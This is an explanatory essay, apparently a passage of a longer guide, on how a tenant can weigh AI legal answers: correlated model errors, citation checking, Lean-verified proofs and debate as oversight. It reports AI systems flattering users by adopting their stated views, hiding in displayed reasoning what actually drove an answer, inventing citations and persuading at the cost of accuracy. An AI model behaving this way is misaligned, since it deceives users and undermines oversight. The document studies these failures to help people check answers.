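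IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes an example from the OpenAI research in which ranking two models by accuracy alone would have put the less trustworthy one first. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini seemed more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined to answer more often and made fewer mistakes.

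Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, because adding a few separate hallucination tests wouldn't remove the incentive to guess. Their argument is persuasive, but scoring can't fully explain the differences between systems. Developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their systems' hallucination rates in June 2026 ranged from 28% to 94%. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the paper, still had a rate of 86%, even though three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

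### Leading questions

All these checks can fail if the tenant's wording suggests an answer. AI systems often lean towards the view a user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people may rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. If the tenant asks ten times "This clause can't be legal, can it?", the system may agree all ten times more because of the wording than because of the law.

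Suppose an AI system answers neutral questions correctly 80% of the time, but when users express a view, it adopts that view in 40% of conversations, whether or not it is correct. A tenant suggests to the system that a clause in their lease is unenforceable. If the tenant is right, the system agrees 88% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8). If the tenant is wrong, it still agrees 52% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2). Agreement is therefore about 1.7 times as likely when the tenant is right as when the tenant is wrong (0.88/0.52), compared with 4 times for the same answer to a neutral question (0.8/0.2). If the tenant initially thought the clause was equally likely to be enforceable or unenforceable, they should be 63% confident that it is unenforceable after the system agrees, compared with 80% if they had asked a neutral question.

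The tenant can ask, without saying which side they are on, whether a court would enforce the clause. They can then ask again with the same facts, once as the tenant and once as the landlord, each hoping to win. If the system tells both sides that they would win, the tenant should give little weight to either answer.

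## When agreement between AI systems counts as evidence

Asking one system the same question ten times can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. A second system may not make that mistake, so the tenant asks another company's chatbot about the lease clause. It also answers that a court would not enforce the clause. How much this should raise the tenant's confidence depends on what the second system would have answered if the first had been wrong.

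### Goldman's analysis of agreement

Goldman works this out with likelihood ratios. Once the first source has answered and the second has agreed,

new odds = odds after the first answer × (chance that the second agrees if the first is right / chance that it agrees if the first is wrong)

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower agrees 100% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds that the guru is right. A thousand followers add no evidence, even though each is as reliable as the guru. Goldman also describes a "non-discriminating reflector", who agrees with the first source just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Whether that rate is 80% or 40%, the ratio is still 1. A second source's agreement is evidence only if that source is more likely to agree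 when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Two sources are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth, learning one's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. They will still agree often, because both tend to be right. Goldman doesn't require full independence, and he describes two ways a second expert can be partly independent. The expert can reach the answer by a separate route, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a different experiment. Or the expert can study the first one's reasons, think of objections the first one missed, and find that those objections fail.

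The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people with no evidence either way could assume that experts are independent. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have often learnt from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. His objection applies even more strongly to AI systems, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

### Two systems that are each right 80% of the time

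Suppose the tenant has no idea whether the clause is enforceable, and each system answers 80% of such yes-or-no questions correctly. The table shows the expected results on 100 questions if the systems made their errors independently, and if the second repeated 60% of the first one's errors.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
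| Only the first right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 8 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 86% |

The first answer alone has 4 to 1 odds of being right. If the second system is independent, it agrees 80% of the time when the first is right and 20% when it is wrong. Agreement is therefore 4 times as likely when the first answer is right, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If the systems' errors overlap, the second agrees on 72 of the 80 questions that the first gets right (90%) and on 12 of the 20 that it gets wrong (60%). Agreement is then only 1.5 times as likely when the first answer is right, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, or an 86% chance.

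The overlapping systems agree on 84 questions and the independent ones on 68, but an answer the overlapping systems agree on is less likely to be right. Asking a second chatbot that nearly always agrees with the first may therefore give the tenant little extra evidence.

### Why further systems add less

If a third independent system agreed, the chance would rise to 98%. If the systems' errors overlap, it would rise much less. When two systems have made the same mistake, the question is probably one that misleads systems of this kind, so a third is even more likely to make the same mistake.

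The beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, can quantify this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies it to panels of AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. With the overlap in the example, a third system would agree 93% of the time if the first two were both right and 73% of the time if they were both wrong, so agreement would be about 1.27 times as likely if they were right. The chance of a right answer would be 88% after three systems agree, 90% after four and 94% after ten, so agreement among ten overlapping systems would be about as strong evidence as agreement between two independent ones.

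Researchers often express this as an effective number of votes,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of systems and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In the example *ρ* is 0.5, so ten systems count as 1.8 votes, and no number of systems can count as more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 votes. The first five supplied 90% of that.

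Models can all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 developers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few problems (the 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%), and models that all fail don't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

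When several AI systems all get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems to four models, and all four got 172 of them (5.7%) wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate at which a whole group agrees on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor". Someone who sees only the answers can't tell these cases from correct agreement.

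### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

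Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, whereas the 60% in the tenant's example is how often the second system is wrong when the first is. Two wrong answers always match on a yes-or-no question but may differ on other questions, so agreement on those can be stronger evidence. Suppose two systems that are each 80% reliable fail independently on four-option questions. On average, in 100 questions, both are right on 64 and both are wrong on 4. If their answers match on 60% of those 4, they agree on 2.4 wrong answers, so an agreed answer is 96% likely to be right, compared with 94% for yes-or-no questions. The tenant can use this by asking each system which statute applies and how much of the deposit the landlord may keep, as well as whether the clause is valid.

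Agreement between AI systems on details is weaker evidence when one wrong answer is especially tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

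similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree, so a score of 0 is the chance level and 1 is the maximum. The tenant's overlapping systems agree 84% of the time and independent ones would agree 68%, so the score is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. They scored 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend.

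Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. Using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, they found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

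Those random pairs mostly answered different requests, so they are a poor guide to how similar answers would be by chance, and Jiang and colleagues say they aren't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. For the tenant, these similarity scores are much weaker evidence of shared errors than the multiple-choice studies.

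Several studies from 2026 report the correlation between systems' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product descriptions. Chen measured 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The last column of the table applies each correlation to the tenant's two systems.

| Where the correlation comes from | Correlation of errors | Chance that the tenant's agreed answer is right |
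|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 0 | 94% |
| Hossain and colleagues, all judges | 0.21 | 90% |
| *SynthAVE*, judges from different model families | 0.34 | 88% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 87% |
| Chen, models from different families | 0.46 | 86% |
| Chen, models from the same family | 0.53 | 85% |
| Identical systems | 1 | 80% |

None of these correlations comes from questions about leases, so the last column is only a rough guide. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, so their figure of 0.21 may be too low for the leading systems.

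The overlap can be larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper cites earlier research that puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising event makes every forecaster err in the same direction, so the comparison would be fairer if people had answered the same questions.

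The errors of some pairs of systems overlap very little. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. The same two model families had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, so a low correlation on one kind of task may not hold for another.

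### Why the errors overlap

The most obvious cause is shared training text. Systems from several companies can learn the same outdated rule or popular misconception from it, which would explain why the models in the Colombian study kept choosing the same wrong option.

Models from one developer usually share things such as training methods and parts of the model itself, as well as text. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on their wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2 points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, after allowing for accuracy and other features. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on estimating quantities, found no clear difference between pairs from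 the same family and other pairs.

Developers also train models on text from other models, which can pass on mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason models from different companies write such similar answers, but developers keep most training details secret, so outsiders can't easily confirm it.

Wrong answer keys can make models' errors seem more alike than they are, because models that give the right answer are all marked wrong. The study of small models found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

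### Getting a more independent second opinion

The tenant can choose a second system from a different developer, and can check the help pages because two products with different names may run the same model. The second system also needs to be good, because a weak one can make its own mistakes. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beat the best one. *SynthAVE*'s panel did better than any of its members, so a group can help, but the tenant shouldn't assume that it will.

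The second system should answer before it sees the first answer. Suppose an otherwise independent system adopts any answer the tenant shows it half the time, and works out its own the other half. It will agree 90% of the time when the first answer is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time when it is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Agreement is then only 1.5 times as likely when the first answer is right as when it is wrong, the same ratio as for systems with overlapping errors, so showing the second system the first answer removes most of the value of the second opinion.

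Asking the second system to grade the first has a related problem. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Once both systems have answered separately, the tenant can show each the other's reasons and look for objections, which is closer to Goldman's second kind of independence.

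If both systems search the web, they may find the same page. Goldman compares this to a rumour, which is no more credible after four people have repeated it. The tenant can tell one system to use only the government's legislation website and the other to use only published court decisions, and compare the links.

A housing lawyer can probably give the most independent second opinion available, since lawyers learn from cases and clients as well as from text. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three AI models diagnose why pupils went wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than with the diagnosis human raters settled on, so a fourth model would probably have been less useful than a person. The lawyer should form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and the tenant can ask whether the lawyer used an AI system to prepare that opinion.

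One lawyer can outweigh several systems. Suppose three systems with overlapping errors answer that the clause is unenforceable, which gives odds of 7.6 to 1 that they are right. A lawyer who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, then says it is enforceable. The lawyer's answer divides those odds by 9, leaving 0.85 to 1, or a 46% chance that the systems are right. If the three systems had been independent of one another, the chance would have been 88%. Goldman similarly argues that a smaller group of scientists can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

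### When the systems disagree

If one system says that the clause is enforceable and the other says that it isn't, one of them is wrong. If they are equally reliable, each is right in half of their disagreements, so the tenant is back at 50%. If one is more reliable, its answer deserves more weight. When a 90% reliable system disagrees with an independent 80% reliable one, the 90% reliable system is right 69% of the time.

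A third system is a poor tie-breaker. Two systems with overlapping errors tend to disagree on harder questions, and in the model above, a third one like them would be right on only 60% of those questions. A majority vote of all three would be right on 82% of all questions, barely more than one system alone, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

The tenant will usually learn more by finding out why the systems disagree. The systems may have assumed different facts, such as the country or the date of the lease. The tenant can ask each system which facts its answer depends on, supply any that are missing, and ask the question again in new conversations. If the systems still disagree, the tenant can look for the exact point where their reasoning differs, such as whether a particular statute covers this kind of lease. A government website may answer that, and a lawyer can answer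 it more quickly and cheaply than a question about the whole dispute.

### Whether judging independence takes expertise

Levy argues that only an insider can tell whether experts in a field depend on one another too much. He says that looking at who trained whom and who cites whom lets outsiders tell experts from cranks but not from skilful imitators, who also have credentials and can blame gatekeeping for their lack of citations. A layperson who tried to judge AI systems by their training history would do even worse, because developers publish little about their training data.

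But the tenant can measure how much two systems' errors overlap without knowing why they overlap. Suppose both systems answer the same 60 past deposit cases and each gets 12 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 2.4 cases (12 × 12/60). If they are both wrong on 7, their errors overlap substantially.

The tenant can also count how often the agreed answers were right, without working out whether the systems are independent. This takes no legal training, because the tenant only has to read who won each case. In this test the systems agreed on 50 cases and were right on 43 of them, or 86%. The Wilson interval is about 74% to 93%, so more cases would help. Hossain and colleagues similarly advise researchers to test ways of combining AI judges on trusted examples before applying them to new ones.

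Levy's argument is weaker for AI systems than for human experts, at least on questions whose answers can be checked, because a layperson can test an AI system on 60 old cases, while few lawyers would agree to such a test for a stranger.

The result may still not carry over to the tenant's lease, because two systems that rarely share errors on old cases could both miss a new statute. The form of the question matters too. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of science questions, all the models failed together more often, on 12.7% of the questions. Without past cases to count, the tenant can still make sure that the two systems come from different companies and answer separately, but can't tell how strong their agreement is as evidence.

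## Checking the sources, proofs and arguments behind an answer

An AI system usually gives some support for its answer, such as a link, a calculation or a paragraph of reasons, and a layperson can check some kinds of support much better than others. The tenant can open a web page and read it. A computer can check a mathematical proof for someone who doesn't understand it. But judging whether a legal argument is sound takes some knowledge of law, so the system's reasons are the hardest part for the tenant to check.

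### Following a citation

Suppose the system cites a page on a government website for its claim that the landlord can't keep the whole deposit. The tenant can check this in four steps:

1. Open the page, using the link or a search for its title.
2. Find the passage, by searching the page for a phrase or number from the answer.
3. Read the passage and the text around it, and ask whether it says what the system claimed.
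4. Check the date of the page, and which places and kinds of lease it covers.

An AI system may cite a source that doesn't exist, or one about something else, such as shop leases when the question is about renting a home. It may also misread a relevant source and cite it for a claim it doesn't support. For example, the page might say that a landlord "may" have to return part of the deposit, while the system reports that the landlord must return all of it.

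Invented sources are the easiest to catch. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked for short literature reviews on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Web search should help, because the system can copy a real address, but some search tools have still given links that don't work. In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked where each came from. The tools answered more than 60% of the questions wrongly, and 154 of the 200 links from the model Grok 3 led to error pages.

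Misread sources are harder to catch, because the tenant has to read the page. Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often cited pages fail to support medical answers. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into separate statements and uses a language model to decide whether the cited pages support each one. Doctors who assessed some of the same material mostly agreed with its decisions. The researchers put 800 medical questions to seven models and found that, depending on the model, the cited pages did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

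If GPT-4o's unsupported statements had been spread at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported (0.7⁵). About half of the answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements probably came in clusters. A tenant who finds one bad citation should therefore be more suspicious of the others in the same answer.

All these systems are at least a year old, and newer ones may cite more carefully. An unsupported statement can be true, but a failed check is still evidence against it. Suppose that cited pages support 90% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A page may support a wrong answer because it is outdated or because it gives a general rule that has an exception. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right before the check, finding that the page supports it raises the chance to 90%, and finding that it doesn't lowers the chance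 to 40%.

Few people check the sources behind an AI answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click a link to the source.

Looking things up doesn't always help the people who do it, either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and the freelancers on 73% to 74%, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

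Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. These freelancers did no better than the others. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. One likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes.

The researchers had reworded most of the questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact text. This made the task harder than checking a citation, where the tenant has to decide only whether a particular page says what the system claims. To guard against confirmation bias, the tenant can also search for the opposite claim, with a query such as "landlord entitled to keep deposit early termination".

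### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check the whole argument. Lean, the language that Epoch AI requires for its test on open Erdős problems, is also a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how it works:

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language, in which "even" means twice some whole number.
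2. The author takes any two even numbers and calls them 2*m* and 2*n*.
3. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*) by a rule of arithmetic that Lean's users have already proved.
4. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, the sum fits the definition of "even".

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, a basic rule or an earlier theorem. If the author had written 2*mn* at the third step, the proof would have failed. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a student or an AI system, so the reader has to trust the kernel instead of the author. Thousands of other proofs rely on the same kernel, and mathematicians can also run a proof through other checkers.

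The reader should also check that the proof has no gaps. In Lean, an author can skip a step by writing "sorry" or add extra assumptions. A built-in command lists everything a proof assumes, so someone with basic computing skills can check for both without following the mathematics.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, it would accept a proof that every number greater than 3 and less than 2 is equal to 7, because no such number exists. Someone who saw only that the proof passed would not know that the theorem was worthless.

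In 2022 a reader of an OpenAI blog post noticed such a mistake in the Lean version of an algebra exercise, which named the wrong function. Polu (2022), who worked on the project, replied that the mistake had made the problem much easier, though the proof was still valid for the statement as written. He said the student contractors who translated the exercises had made mistakes before.

### The 722 manuscripts

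OpenAI has since used Lean for research on a large scale. On 1 August 2026 it published ten results, each with a proof in Lean, in a document that runs to 249 pages according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI credits the arguments to its AI system but takes responsibility for their correctness. A correct proof in Lean isn't necessarily new, however. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

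On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems.

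OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing a set of 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

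A layperson can't find a sign error in a research paper, but can find out whether a result has a computer-checked proof in Lean. They also need to know which result the proof is for. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) describes, in its reference list, OpenAI's Lean file for one group of results. The group's title is about recovering a shape's geometry from measurements on part of its boundary, but according to the list, the file proves a different result, about electrical conductivity. Someone who knew only that the group had a Lean file could easily have thought it proved the result in the title.

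A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They wrote a false proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. In it, they factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Anyone can check that this is wrong by setting *x* to 0, which gives 1 for the original expression and −1 for the factored one. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, although the written proof was wrong.

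They found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It published a Lean version with the written proof. In one step, the written proof limits the size of a function by using four more derivatives (rates of change) than the limit covers, while the Lean version needs five and so proves slightly less. In another step, the two versions reach different limits by different arguments.

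Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong. Hansen said he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two separate proofs. A mismatch between the two proofs hardly matters to someone who only wants to know if the theorem is true, but a mathematician who reuses a step from the written version could be relying on something that nobody has checked.

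Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. People can still check a particular translation, and a layperson can ask whether specialists who don't work for the developer have done so. A theorem's formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so specialists can check what the statement means without reading every step of the proof. They also have to check the definitions the statement uses.

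Sometimes outsiders have nothing to check. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until it is released, a layperson has only OpenAI's word and any trust they have in the committee.

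The tenant can't get a Lean proof about the lease, because nobody has written housing law in a form that Lean could check. But a computer can check parts of the answer. If the system calculates the interest on a late deposit, the tenant can redo the sum in a spreadsheet. If it writes a program to do the sum, the tenant can try the program on cases with known results. Unlike a proof, which covers every case that fits the statement, these tests cover only the cases the tenant tries.

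### Whether reasons help people spot mistakes

Most answers come with reasons in ordinary prose. In a good explanation, each reason is true and together they support the conclusion. Goldman uses the term "direct justification" for cases where a listener believes the conclusion because they can see for themselves that the explanation is good, but a layperson can seldom see this.

Experiments show that explanations can increase people's trust in an answer whether or not it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants answer factual questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

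Suppose, to use invented figures, that a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, and people who see only its answers accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They accept 56 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates by 15 percentage points, they accept 68 right answers and 13 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right falls slightly, from 85% to 84%. People get more right answers, which is useful if they would otherwise have had no answer, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

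*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024) compared explanations with sources by asking 80 people to judge factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate. People who read explanations were faster, but they tended to believe ChatGPT when its explanation was wrong. Showing people explanations for and against each claim reduced this problem, though they still did no better than people who used the search engine.

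Many newer systems also display "reasoning", a text that the model writes before its final answer. Writing it tends to make the answer more accurate, but the text may not show how the model reached the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) showed this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

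Lack and colleagues argue that showing an AI system's reasoning encourages people to defer to it for the wrong reasons. Text such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" makes the system look like a careful thinker. If people also believe that AI is more intelligent or objective than they are, they may let it decide for them. Many products show only a summary of the reasoning, or a label such as "analysing", which gives the user even less to check. Lack and colleagues cite research in which an explanation with random content still seemed to increase people's trust.

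Their argument is based on other people's research, not a new experiment, and they acknowledge that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily make people defer more. They want to discourage asking AI systems to give users reasons for their answers, and want AI literacy training to warn against it. This goes too far for a layperson who uses the reasons as a list of things to check. If the system says that the clause is void because a certain statute limits deposits to five weeks' rent, the tenant knows which statute to look up and what limit to look for in it.

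### How persuasive AI systems are

If the tenant can't check the AI's reasons, how convincing they seem is poor evidence that the answer is right, because AI systems have become very good at persuading people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

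Persuasive systems aren't necessarily more truthful. In an earlier study of political persuasion (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims the models made. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive models gave people a lot of information, which a layperson could easily mistake for expertise.

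The tenant can see this by asking the system for the best case that the clause is enforceable and, in a new conversation, the best case that it isn't. If both seem equally convincing, the original answer's reasons would probably have seemed just as convincing if the answer had been wrong, so a convincing explanation is little evidence that the answer is right (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

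### Judging a debate

A layperson who can't judge either expert's argument on its own may learn something from how the experts answer each other. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, which he distinguishes from debating skill. The best explanation may be that the first expert knows more, which makes that expert's conclusion more likely to be right. Goldman calls the layperson's justification for believing it indirect, because it depends on how the experts perform and not on the layperson's own view of the evidence.

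Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign of expertise. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as in court cases. Levy thinks a layperson can't separate knowledge from polished delivery at all, and he expects well-prepared advocates to come across better than real experts who aren't skilled debaters.

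AI systems offer a way to reduce this problem, because the same model can argue both sides with equal skill. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such debates in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the developer rewards the winner. In one of their examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a faster service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to settle how long a passport takes, rather than compare every possible holiday.

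The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A false argument must contain an error somewhere, and the opponent has a reason to point it out. In an idealised mathematical model with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle much harder questions by judging a debate than by reading a single written proof. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two competing systems chose them. This is weak evidence about human judges, because a persuasive speaker can sway a person but not a program that identifies digits.

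Early studies with human judges were encouraging. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate the answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters that could quote from the story, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%.

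Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is evidence against Levy's worry, at least when both sides are equally skilled and the judge can rely on their quotations. The tenant is in a worse position than the judges in these studies, who could have answered the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story. The tenant can read the lease and the statute and still not know how a court would apply them.

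Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also improved on the judges' own answers when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but it didn't do so consistently on other kinds of question, such as mathematics.

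A single adviser who is wrong half the time is also easy to beat, because always believing the adviser gives the right answer only 50% of the time. The tenant's system is probably right much more often, so for a layperson the fairer comparison is with simply accepting the system's answer.

Recchia and colleagues made that comparison in their other experiment. They gave 192 people four questions each from the same four subjects. On their own, people were right 55% of the time. The participants then questioned GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, in effect a debate with one speech on each side.

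| Who answered | Share right |
|---|---|
| People on their own | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then questioned the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The difference between the two groups who questioned the model could easily be due to chance, and neither did better than the model alone. Reading both arguments seemed to help people when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. In 72 cases, people got the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when they asked again. In 40 others, people noticed that its replies contradicted each other or pieced together the right answer from several replies. They might not be able to do this with a newer model that makes consistent mistakes.

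Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI system did better than the people or the system did alone. Part of the success probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the system's answer when they didn't. A layperson can't improve on the system in this way, because they don't know any of the answers.

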